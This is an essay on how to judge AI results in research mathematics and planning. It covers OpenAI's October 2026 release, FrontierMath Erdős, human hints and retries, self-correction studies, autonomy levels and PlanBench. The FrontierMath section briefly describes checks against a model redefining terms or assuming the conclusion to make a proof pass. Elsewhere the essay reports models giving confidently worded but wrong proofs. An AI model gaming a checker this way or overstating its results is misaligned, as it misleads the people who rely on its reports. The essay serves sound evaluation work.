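On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a far larger set of results: 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an "internal frontier model". OpenAI also said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

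Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 problems have full solutions, another 27% have solutions for special cases, and 42% have complete Lean proofs. The success rate depends on which of these we count.

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
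| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

After the August release, outsiders knew of ten successes, which were consistent with almost any success rate. After October, they also knew that the model had failed to fully solve about 94% of the 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. Publishing 234 full solutions in one day is extraordinary, but a mathematician who picks a problem from a list like OpenAI's should still expect the model to fail.

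Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, based on OpenAI's average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts in the disclosure cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution, or about 17 times the cost of the successful attempt alone. The true figure may be higher, since failed attempts often run longer.

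However, the 9.3% rate depends on which problems OpenAI put on its list. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45%, according to Leech and colleagues, who also count results on 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-compiled ranking of open problems. OpenAI posed at most 500 of these, so the model's rate on them was at least 18%, about twice its overall rate. How famous a problem is evidently doesn't predict very well how hard it is for a model.

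The 372 results also didn't all come from the same procedure. One of the most striking is a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. It was the first result to exclude zeros from a whole strip of the region where they might lie, and OpenAI says that it didn't come from the standard procedure. The description "a single prompt to a single agent" therefore applies to most of the release but not to this theorem.

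Outsiders have little information about even the standard procedure, because OpenAI published only ten of the 372 prompts, each with a summary of what the model tried. A prompt can simply state the problem, or it can add a page of advice on which methods look promising, which is much more help. If OpenAI chose the ten, they may not be typical.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues add that another 14 proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Three is a small share of the release, but errors aren't independent, because some of the manuscripts build on one another. For example, the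 proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. A complete Lean proof protects against errors like the one behind the withdrawals, since Lean would have rejected the wrong sign.

### Sixty-eight problems fixed in advance

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched with Bloom in September 2026, is a systematic evaluation. Its designers fixed the problems, conditions and scoring beforehand and report every result. From the 652 Erdős problems then open, Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the choice is personal. Seven of the problems, for instance, concern Sidon sets (sets in which all sums of two members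 differ), a favourite topic of Bloom's.

Each model works without human guidance and has a budget of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. A separate program compares its Lean proof or disproof with a trusted copy of the problem. The program rejects the submission if the model has redefined a term to make the conjecture trivial or added the conclusion as an assumption.

In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

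Astra solved a third problem during the benchmark run, but the attempt cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. Erdős's Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom tracked its spending using another model's, which gave it nearly twice the intended budget. They applied the limit afterwards and left the result out of the score, so it counts as a failure here, although a company announcing its best work would have led with it.

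With so few successes, the scores alone can't rank the models. A model that fails on all 68 problems could still have a success rate of up to 4.3% on problems of that kind (the 95% upper bound), which is higher than Astra's score. The repeated attempts are more informative. Across the benchmark run and the later, less systematic attempts, Astra resolved one of its two conjectures six times out of six and the other four times out of four, always for less than $300. The other models each failed on both. If any of them had been as good as Astra at those two problems, it would very probably have solved at least one. Astra would probably score about 3% again in a second run, because the three other conjectures it resolved in extra attempts always cost more than the limit.

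This 3% and the 5.9% of full solutions in OpenAI's release can't be used to compare how good the systems are, because the tests differed in their problems and budgets as well as their models. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model, and Epoch AI used a pre-release version of Astra. Bloom picked problems that he thought especially difficult from the work of one mathematician, whereas OpenAI's list covered most of mathematics.

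The definition of success may matter most. OpenAI counted a correct paper whether or not it came with a Lean proof, but FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for an argument that the model can't formalize in time. OpenAI would count an 18-page proof like the one for the unit distance problem as a full solution. In the benchmark, the model would almost certainly have run out of money before finishing the 1.2 million lines of formalization. Epoch AI therefore qualifies its finding that AI doesn't yet have a high chance of solving such a problem, adding "at least not if it has to formalize the result" for $300.

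Similar success rates can also come from problems of very different difficulty. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, or 2.5%, close to Astra's 3%. But their list contained whatever volunteers had formalized, including variants and parts of problems, while Bloom had chosen the problems on his list for their difficulty.

Problems that both projects tried provide better evidence. According to Epoch AI, many of the 17 conjectures on Bloom's list that had been solved by 29 October were solved in OpenAI's release. The October model evidently solved more of them than Astra, which solved two under the benchmark's rules. We can't tell from this overlap how much of the gap is due to a better model and how much to the freedom to write ordinary prose.

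Adamczewski and Bloom say that controlled conditions deal with every shortcoming on their list except contamination. They address contamination through their choice of problems, since a model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist when its training ended. This protection weakens as people and AI systems publish solutions, which then enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI can drop any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends, but this makes the test smaller. Only 51 of the 68 conjectures would remain for a model trained on everything published up to the end of October 2026.

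## Human hints, retries and selection

A proof doesn't show how much people helped the model find it. A person can give the model a hint, tell it that an answer is wrong, or run it several times and keep the best attempt. Any of these can turn a failure into a success, and people often do them without noticing.

### The horse that did arithmetic

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans did well even with strangers if they knew the answer, but usually failed if the questioner didn't know it or stood out of sight. Pfungst found that, without realizing it, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count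 reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped tapping.

Kambhampati distrusts repeated prompting by hand because a person who knows the answer can keep objecting to the model's guesses until one is right. The person's decision to stop reveals the answer, as the questioners' movements did for the horse Clever Hans. In his view, the credit or blame for the final accuracy belongs to the person. The method is also of doubtful use when the person doesn't know the answer and can't check it, because nobody knows when to stop.

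Kambhampati asks whether a person or a program writes any follow-up prompts, who certifies that the final answer is correct, and whether the prompts add knowledge of the problem or only tell the model to try again. Telling the model to try again can be serious help even when the prompt adds no knowledge.

### What "try again" is worth

Suppose a guesser who knows nothing about the subject answers a question with four options, and the tester says only "wrong, try again" after each wrong answer. With r retries, a guesser who never repeats an option succeeds with probability (r + 1)/4, and one who forgets the earlier guesses succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)^(r+1).

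| Retries | Score if the guesser remembers | Score if the guesser forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 68% |

A tester who allows three retries on four-option questions can report a perfect score for a guesser who knows nothing. Each "wrong" eliminates an option, so after the third only the right answer is left, even if the tester never discusses the question.

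This help is harder to spot in an ordinary chat. A user who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers is telling the model which answers are wrong. Asking it after every answer removes the clue. Choosing among finished attempts has a similar effect to allowing retries. If someone runs the forgetful guesser four times, there is a 68% chance that at least one attempt is correct, and they can show only that one.

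Retries help much less when there are many possible answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, four random guesses succeed 0.4% of the time. But a model's guesses are rarely random, and the right answer may be among its first dozen attempts even if the model can't identify it.

### Colouring graphs with GPT-4

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested whether feedback helps a model reason or just gives it more guesses. They used graph colouring, in which the solver colours each point of a network so that no two linked points match, using a limited number of colours. They generated 100 random networks of 10 to 17 points, which were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 then tried to colour them under several procedures, some of which allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

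| Procedure | Networks coloured correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One answer, no feedback | 16 |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 1 |
| A program says only that the answer is wrong | About 40 |
| A program points out one error | About 40 |
| A program lists every error | About 40 |
| 15 separate answers, from which a program picks out any correct one | 40 |

Self-criticism made the results worse because GPT-4 kept revising after it had reached a correct answer. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 sessions but never identified one as correct. In 39 of those sessions, it reported conflicts that didn't exist and went on to give a wrong answer. In the other session, the correct colouring was kept only because it came in the last round. In a separate test, Stechly and colleagues showed GPT-4 100 correct colourings, and it accepted two.

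The program's feedback raised the score from 16 to about 40. However, a full list of errors helped no more than the word "wrong", and 15 independent guesses did just as well. The gain therefore came from extra attempts and a checker that could recognise a success. The 100 networks tested were too few to rule out a benefit of a few points from detailed feedback. The experiment also covered only one kind of puzzle and one model, which is now very old.

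### Do newer models correct themselves?

More recent models can do some of what GPT-4 couldn't. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers with no outside feedback. The models had to revisit every answer, right or wrong, so the request didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the solver sets each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Like graph colourings, SAT solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

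Revision helped much less on multiple-choice questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed another 9.3% from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more right answers wrong than it corrected. A likely reason is that a model can check its solution to a logical formula by substituting the values back in, but often can check a multiple-choice answer only by solving the problem again.

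The prompts for the multiple-choice tests also had an extra step for written criticism, so the kind of task may not explain the whole gap. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with fresh attempts that used the same amount of compute, the comparison that had explained GPT-4's gains in 2023.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate, because stronger models' errors are deeper. Stav and colleagues' figures only partly fit this finding. On open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro fixed about 9% of its errors, while the four weaker models fixed between 14% and 24%. But on SAT, it fixed all of its few errors, and none of the other models fixed all of theirs.

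Research mathematics is much harder to check. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind harness with three parts that use the same Gemini model to generate a solution, look for flaws and revise it. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and it returned 212 solutions that had passed its own check. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and several of those answers were already in the literature.

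### First Proof's first batch

When a model can't reliably check its own proofs, people are tempted to help, and an open competition can do little to stop them. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They say they had proved each result in about five pages or less and had kept the proofs off the internet. Anyone could try the problems before the team released its solutions about a week later.

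Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that First Proof's rules banned human mathematical input, but that nobody supervised the participants. The First Proof team encouraged participants to publish complete transcripts and warned that the problem set wasn't a benchmark, since it had only ten problems and no formal grading scheme.

When Abouzaid and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think themselves, they allowed one attempt at each problem and did not reply to the answers. They expected that they could have got better answers by interacting with the models. The models produced confidently worded proofs of all ten results, but only those for the ninth and tenth problems were correct.

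Those two successes were autonomous, but both may have relied partly on recall. Howlett reports that a nearly identical proof for the ninth problem already existed. The tenth problem came from Tamara Kolda, who describes the models' two answers in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Both answers used a published technique that wasn't in her own solution, and neither cited it. She suspected a common source only because the answers were so similar, and she had to track it down herself. A sketch of a proof for the first problem had also been online, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

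OpenAI entered with an internal model that was still in training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its claim about problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought its proofs for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were likely to be correct.

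The announcement also describes how people helped. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After expert feedback, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They relayed messages between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts by human judgment. OpenAI called this "limited human supervision" and conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

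The model had substantial human help, judged by Kambhampati's questions. People wrote the prompts and decided which proofs to submit. Recommending a strategy adds knowledge, because it tells the model which of its ideas looked promising to a mathematician. Asking the model to clarify a step may only improve the writing, but it can also point the model to a gap in the proof.

Retries and selection could by themselves account for the difference between the organisers' two successes and OpenAI's five. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of proving each of the ten results on any attempt. With one attempt at each, it will prove two on average. With three attempts at each and a perfect judge to choose among them, it will prove about five, because the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real problems vary in difficulty and real judges make mistakes, so this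 calculation doesn't rule out that OpenAI's model was better than GPT-5.2 Pro, but the scores don't show that it was.

The case that the model did its own reasoning is stronger for some of the five proofs than for others. Public models had solved problems 9 and 10 in one attempt, so OpenAI's model may well have needed no help with those. Help could have mattered more on problems 4, 5 and 6, but the announcement doesn't say what kind of help each problem received. OpenAI added an appendix with examples meant to simulate its staff's interactions with the model, but only the actual transcripts could show which ideas came from the staff and which from the model. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked of entries with human involvement, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" First Proof planned tighter controls for its second batch.

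### Levels of autonomy

Announcements can use the word "autonomous" for very different amounts of human involvement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes that problem as the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously, but it also reports that people consulted GPT-5.2 Pro and then used its response to run a second system, Harmonic's Aristotle. The result could still be autonomous if they only carried text from one system to the other, but not if they decided which response was worth passing on.

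Feng and colleagues propose a standard scale, the Autonomous Mathematics Research Levels, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. The scale uses a letter to show who supplied the mathematics.

| Level | Who supplied the core mathematics | Example from Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| H | Mainly people, with minor help from AI | Aletheia improved a bound in a paper on algorithms |
| C | People and AI, both in an essential way | Aletheia outlined a proof, and two mathematicians worked out the details |
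| A | AI, with no essential human intervention | Aletheia calculated a set of constants in geometry from three successive questions |

A number from 0 (a student exercise) to 4 (a landmark of its generation) indicates the result's significance. The geometry result is A2, meaning autonomous and publishable, while most of Aletheia's new Erdős results are A0. Feng and colleagues also propose an interaction card that lists, in order, what the people asked and what the AI contributed, and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

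Level A is looser than strict autonomy. Feng and colleagues assign it to their Erdős results even though people corrected minor inaccuracies in some solutions. The levels also don't account for selection, because they describe only finished results. Mathematicians found Aletheia's new level A Erdős solutions by sorting through 212 candidates, most of them wrong. Feng and colleagues say that successes are rare, but a reader who sees only "A2" wouldn't know this.

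### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, checked in Lean, that such a flow can break down under a smooth external force. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together as agents, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimated computing cost of several million dollars.

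OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's staff directed the agents. They gave groups different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set easier problems. When one group unexpectedly solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Later they used Codex, another OpenAI tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

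This could be level A or level C, depending on what counts as "essential". OpenAI describes no mathematical idea that came from its staff, and the agents produced the Euler solution themselves, which supports A. But deciding which problem to pursue and which partial result to build on is a large part of research, which supports C. OpenAI could test whether the steering was essential by running the agents again with only the problem statement, but that could cost millions of dollars more. Under the strict definition, the run wasn't autonomous because the staff passed on hints and selected results.

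The public dispute was about a different kind of help, the alleged use of other researchers' work. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They had worked on the programme for about a year with several companies' models, including OpenAI's, so their result is a clear case of level C. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method for the full problem.

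OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of a solution prompted its effort, and recognises that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. But it says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. Sébastien Bubeck, now at OpenAI, also denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. He said OpenAI's agents had solved their version of the Euler problem, which has no external force, by a totally different method. Scientific American notes, however, that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out.

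A similar method isn't strong evidence of copying, because both teams had a published source for it. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their construction needed an external force that wasn't smooth, and both teams found ways to smooth it. Quanta Magazine quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, as calling Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the method without a hint from anyone. The autonomy levels don't cover reliance on earlier work, which human mathematicians also rely on, or reliance on users' data. An interaction card would show what the staff typed, but not what was in the training data.

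The result's significance is also disputed. The proof solves the prize problem as written, but another report in Scientific American explains that many experts had imagined the problem without an external force and may see the proof as using a loophole. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that such a proof is an answer but not yet a solution, because a solution must also be intelligible to mathematicians. That objection affects the number on the scale but is irrelevant to whether the agents found the proof by themselves.

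Disputes like this could arise in any field where researchers share unpublished work with a model. Suppose a company's agents find a new enzyme, and a university team says it had already described the enzyme to the company's model in private chats. The agents may have found it independently, the chats may have entered the training data, or staff who had heard of the work may have steered the search. A full record of the prompts would reveal any steering done through prompts, but only the company's training records could show whether it had trained the model on the chats.

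### Can a harness be autonomous?

One reply to the Clever Hans argument is that a harness can do the checking and retrying, so the whole system needs no person. This is correct, and Kambhampati recommends this arrangement. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a good example, a harness called Aria. Its task was to prove 4,257 lemmas (small supporting theorems) from Iris, a framework for verifying software. One agent writes a proof and submits it to Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. If Coq rejects the proof, another agent receives the error message, revises the proof and tries again. Aria proved all the lemmas in about 380 hours, and a person only had to start it.

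Aria's follow-up prompts add a lot of knowledge, since they contain Coq's error messages and whatever remains to be proved. But none of this comes from someone who already knows a proof, and Coq can check proofs that nobody has seen before. This is the important difference between Aria and the four-option guesser. A program with the answer key could send the guesser "wrong, try again" until it scored 100%, with no person involved, but that system would be useless for any question that isn't in the key.

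Retries are riskier when the checker is a model. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI checker that examined a flawed Aletheia proof ten times and missed the error once. If a harness keeps submitting flawed proofs to a checker that misses 10% of them, there is a 52% chance that the checker will have accepted one by the seventh submission. The system is still autonomous, but more retries can produce more false successes as well as more real ones.

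Even when a system is autonomous and correct, its success doesn't show what the model can do alone. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly to Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same underlying model without Aletheia's harness. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much compute per problem as Aletheia. It also failed on all three questions behind the A2 geometry result.

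This comparison is unfair to Deep Think, because Feng and colleagues chose problems that Aletheia had already solved. If they had chosen problems that Deep Think had solved, Aletheia might have missed some. Their test on 30 olympiad-style problems avoids this bias, and Aletheia also did better than Deep Think on that test at every compute level they tried. It scored 95.1% and returned no answer to one problem.

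A claim about a model therefore needs a test that keeps the harness the same and changes the model, as FrontierMath Erdős does. A claim about a system should list all its parts, including any people. OpenAI attributes the Navier–Stokes proof to "an internal OpenAI system". That is more accurate than crediting the model, because thousands of communicating agents worked on the proof and staff decided what the agents should work on. The result doesn't show whether a single copy of the model could have found the proof from the problem statement.

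## Planning tests with automatic checking

Planning problems suit systematic evaluation because one program can generate thousands of them and another can check the answers. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind built by Kambhampati's group. Researchers have used it or harder successors since, so the results also show how much the models have changed.

### Three blocks and a hand

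A planning problem consists of objects, available actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can occur, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a list of actions in order. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold just before that action occurs and the goal holds at the end.

In Blocksworld, a classic example, a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table or unstack one from another block, but only if the hand is empty and the block being moved is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. The hand can then put the block down on the table or stack it on another clear block.

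Suppose that block C is on A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds C |
| 2. Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
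| 4. Stack B on C | The hand holds B; C is clear | B is on C |
| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6. Stack A on B | The hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B, which is on C |

Without the second action, the plan still reads well, but it isn't valid because picking up B requires an empty hand and the hand is still holding C. Someone skimming a 40-step plan could easily miss an error like this.

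### How PlanBench marks a plan

PlanBench generates random starting states and goals in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, and translates them into English using a fixed template for each fact and action. The model receives the rules, usually with one solved example, and then the new problem. A program converts the model's answer back into formal actions. A validator called VAL then checks that each action's preconditions are met and that the plan reaches the goal.

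VAL accepts any valid plan, because it doesn't compare plans with a reference answer. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It unnecessarily moved the red block to the table first and took six steps instead of four, but VAL still counted the plan as a success. A separate part of the benchmark asks for an optimal plan.

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 Logistics problems, in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. It also has simpler tasks, such as predicting the state after a series of actions. Including all the variants, it has about 26,250 prompts.

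The least reliable step is extracting the plan from the model's text. PlanBench marks an answer wrong if the program can't find a plan in it, so a formatting error can be counted as a planning error. When OpenAI's o1 didn't keep to the required format, the testers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, translate its answers into PDDL. In principle, the translator could introduce errors into a correct plan or fix an incorrect one before VAL checks it.

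### GPT-4 and the renamed blocks

In 2023 Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and its predecessors in two modes. In the autonomous mode, the model had to produce a valid plan by itself. GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems when the prompt included a solved example and 210 when it didn't. It solved at most 28 of the 200 Logistics problems. The researchers also gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 people solved theirs.

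In the other mode, GPT-4 wrote a first draft for LPG, a conventional planner that repairs flaws in a plan until it is valid. Most of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans were wrong, but LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from them, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20 from a random one.

The researchers also sent VAL's error messages back to GPT-4 for up to 15 rounds, and it solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems that it had previously failed. However, they didn't compare this with 15 fresh attempts, and in the later graph-colouring experiment, fresh attempts did as well as feedback.

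The best-known result came from replacing the names of actions and facts with random strings or misleading words, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "feast" for "unstack". The prompt still gave all the rules, and the renaming would make the problems no harder for a conventional planner. The organisers of a 1998 planning competition had used the same trick to check that planners weren't relying on special knowledge of a familiar problem. Without a solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 problems with the original names, one with the misleading words and none with the random strings. Its plans for the renamed problems also no longer helped LPG.

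Valmeekam and colleagues inferred that GPT-4's successes were "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning", since a system that reasons should still solve the problems when the names change. The collapse in GPT-4's performance after the renaming is strong evidence that it wasn't working from the stated rules alone. But it might have been able to reason a little about familiar concepts and not about strange ones, as is true of many people. The 50 human participants saw only the ordinary problems, so we don't know how well they would have done with renamed actions such as "feast one object from another".

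Two later results support the original inference. Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 a list translating the strange names back into the ordinary ones. This should have removed most of the difficulty if GPT-4 could combine translating with planning, but its score rose only to 10%. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model that scored 0% on renamed Blocksworld despite extra training on planning problems. It tended to ignore the new names and answer with actions from the original version, as we would expect from recall.

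### o1 and the return of the same test

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on the same 600 Blocksworld problems (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). It solved 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings as names. The researchers had created the random strings for this test, so the model couldn't have seen the problems renamed this way in training.

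The ordinary score was less impressive than it looked, because none of those problems has more than five blocks or needs more than 16 steps. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 of them and wrote a full plan for 54. (For the other 19, it returned an empty plan without saying that the goal was impossible.)

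It was also expensive, at $42 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, at practically no cost.

Earlier in 2024, Kambhampati had argued that nothing in the training of language models suggested they could do principled reasoning. He and his colleagues revised that view in October, when *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-preview had solved 94% of ordinary Logistics problems and 52% of renamed ones. They described earlier language models as approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained to be "an approximate reasoner". They still recommended pairing the model with a verifier. The group's 2025 objection to treating intermediate tokens as thoughts is consistent with this change, because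 a plan can be valid whether or not the text before it accurately describes how the model found it.

### Frontier models against conventional planners

Once o1 had nearly reached 100% on the small Blocksworld problems, researchers needed harder ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The prompt contained two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. VAL checked the plans.

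They compared the models with LAMA, the conventional planner most often used in such studies, and with two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The planners had 30 minutes per problem. The scores below include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in a 2026 revision.

| System | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with random names, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
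| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. One wrong step would have made any of these plans invalid.

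These results overturn two conclusions from 2023: that language models can't plan by themselves even in simple domains, and that they fail almost completely when the names change. The conclusion that planners need far fewer computing resources still holds. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips.

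Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu also depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But Gemini solved 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Without the sandwich problems, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201.

Language models have done even better on more recent tests. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a Blocksworld test, taking about 102 seconds each. Fast Downward, which had done so well on PlanBench, solved only 13 within a limit of 300 seconds. But the testers deliberately chose problems that would strain conventional planners. Fast Downward wins easily on small problems, so neither result shows which is the better planner in general.

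Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found a similar reversal. They work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on building one tower from blocks scattered among many others. The shortest plan takes two actions for each block in the way and two for each block of the new tower after the first, so they could calculate its length. Beyond about 25 target blocks, LAMA either failed or found increasingly wasteful plans. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks.

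The model was not consistent, however. It solved about 58% of the problems in this set and found a shortest plan for 21%. When each old tower held two target blocks, it still solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 10%. The range in which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which Bohnet and colleagues call a "zone of instability", is harder for a user to deal with than a fixed limit.

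### Do the names still matter?

Renaming still lowers the scores of most models, and researchers disagree about what this means. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) says the drops confirm that recent progress rests on "world-knowledge exploitation rather than symbolic search". This is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, which lost 41% of its successes in Corrêa and colleagues' test, but much less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 6%. A drop shows that familiar names help a model, but Gemini still solved 231 problems with random names, so it often doesn't need familiar ones.

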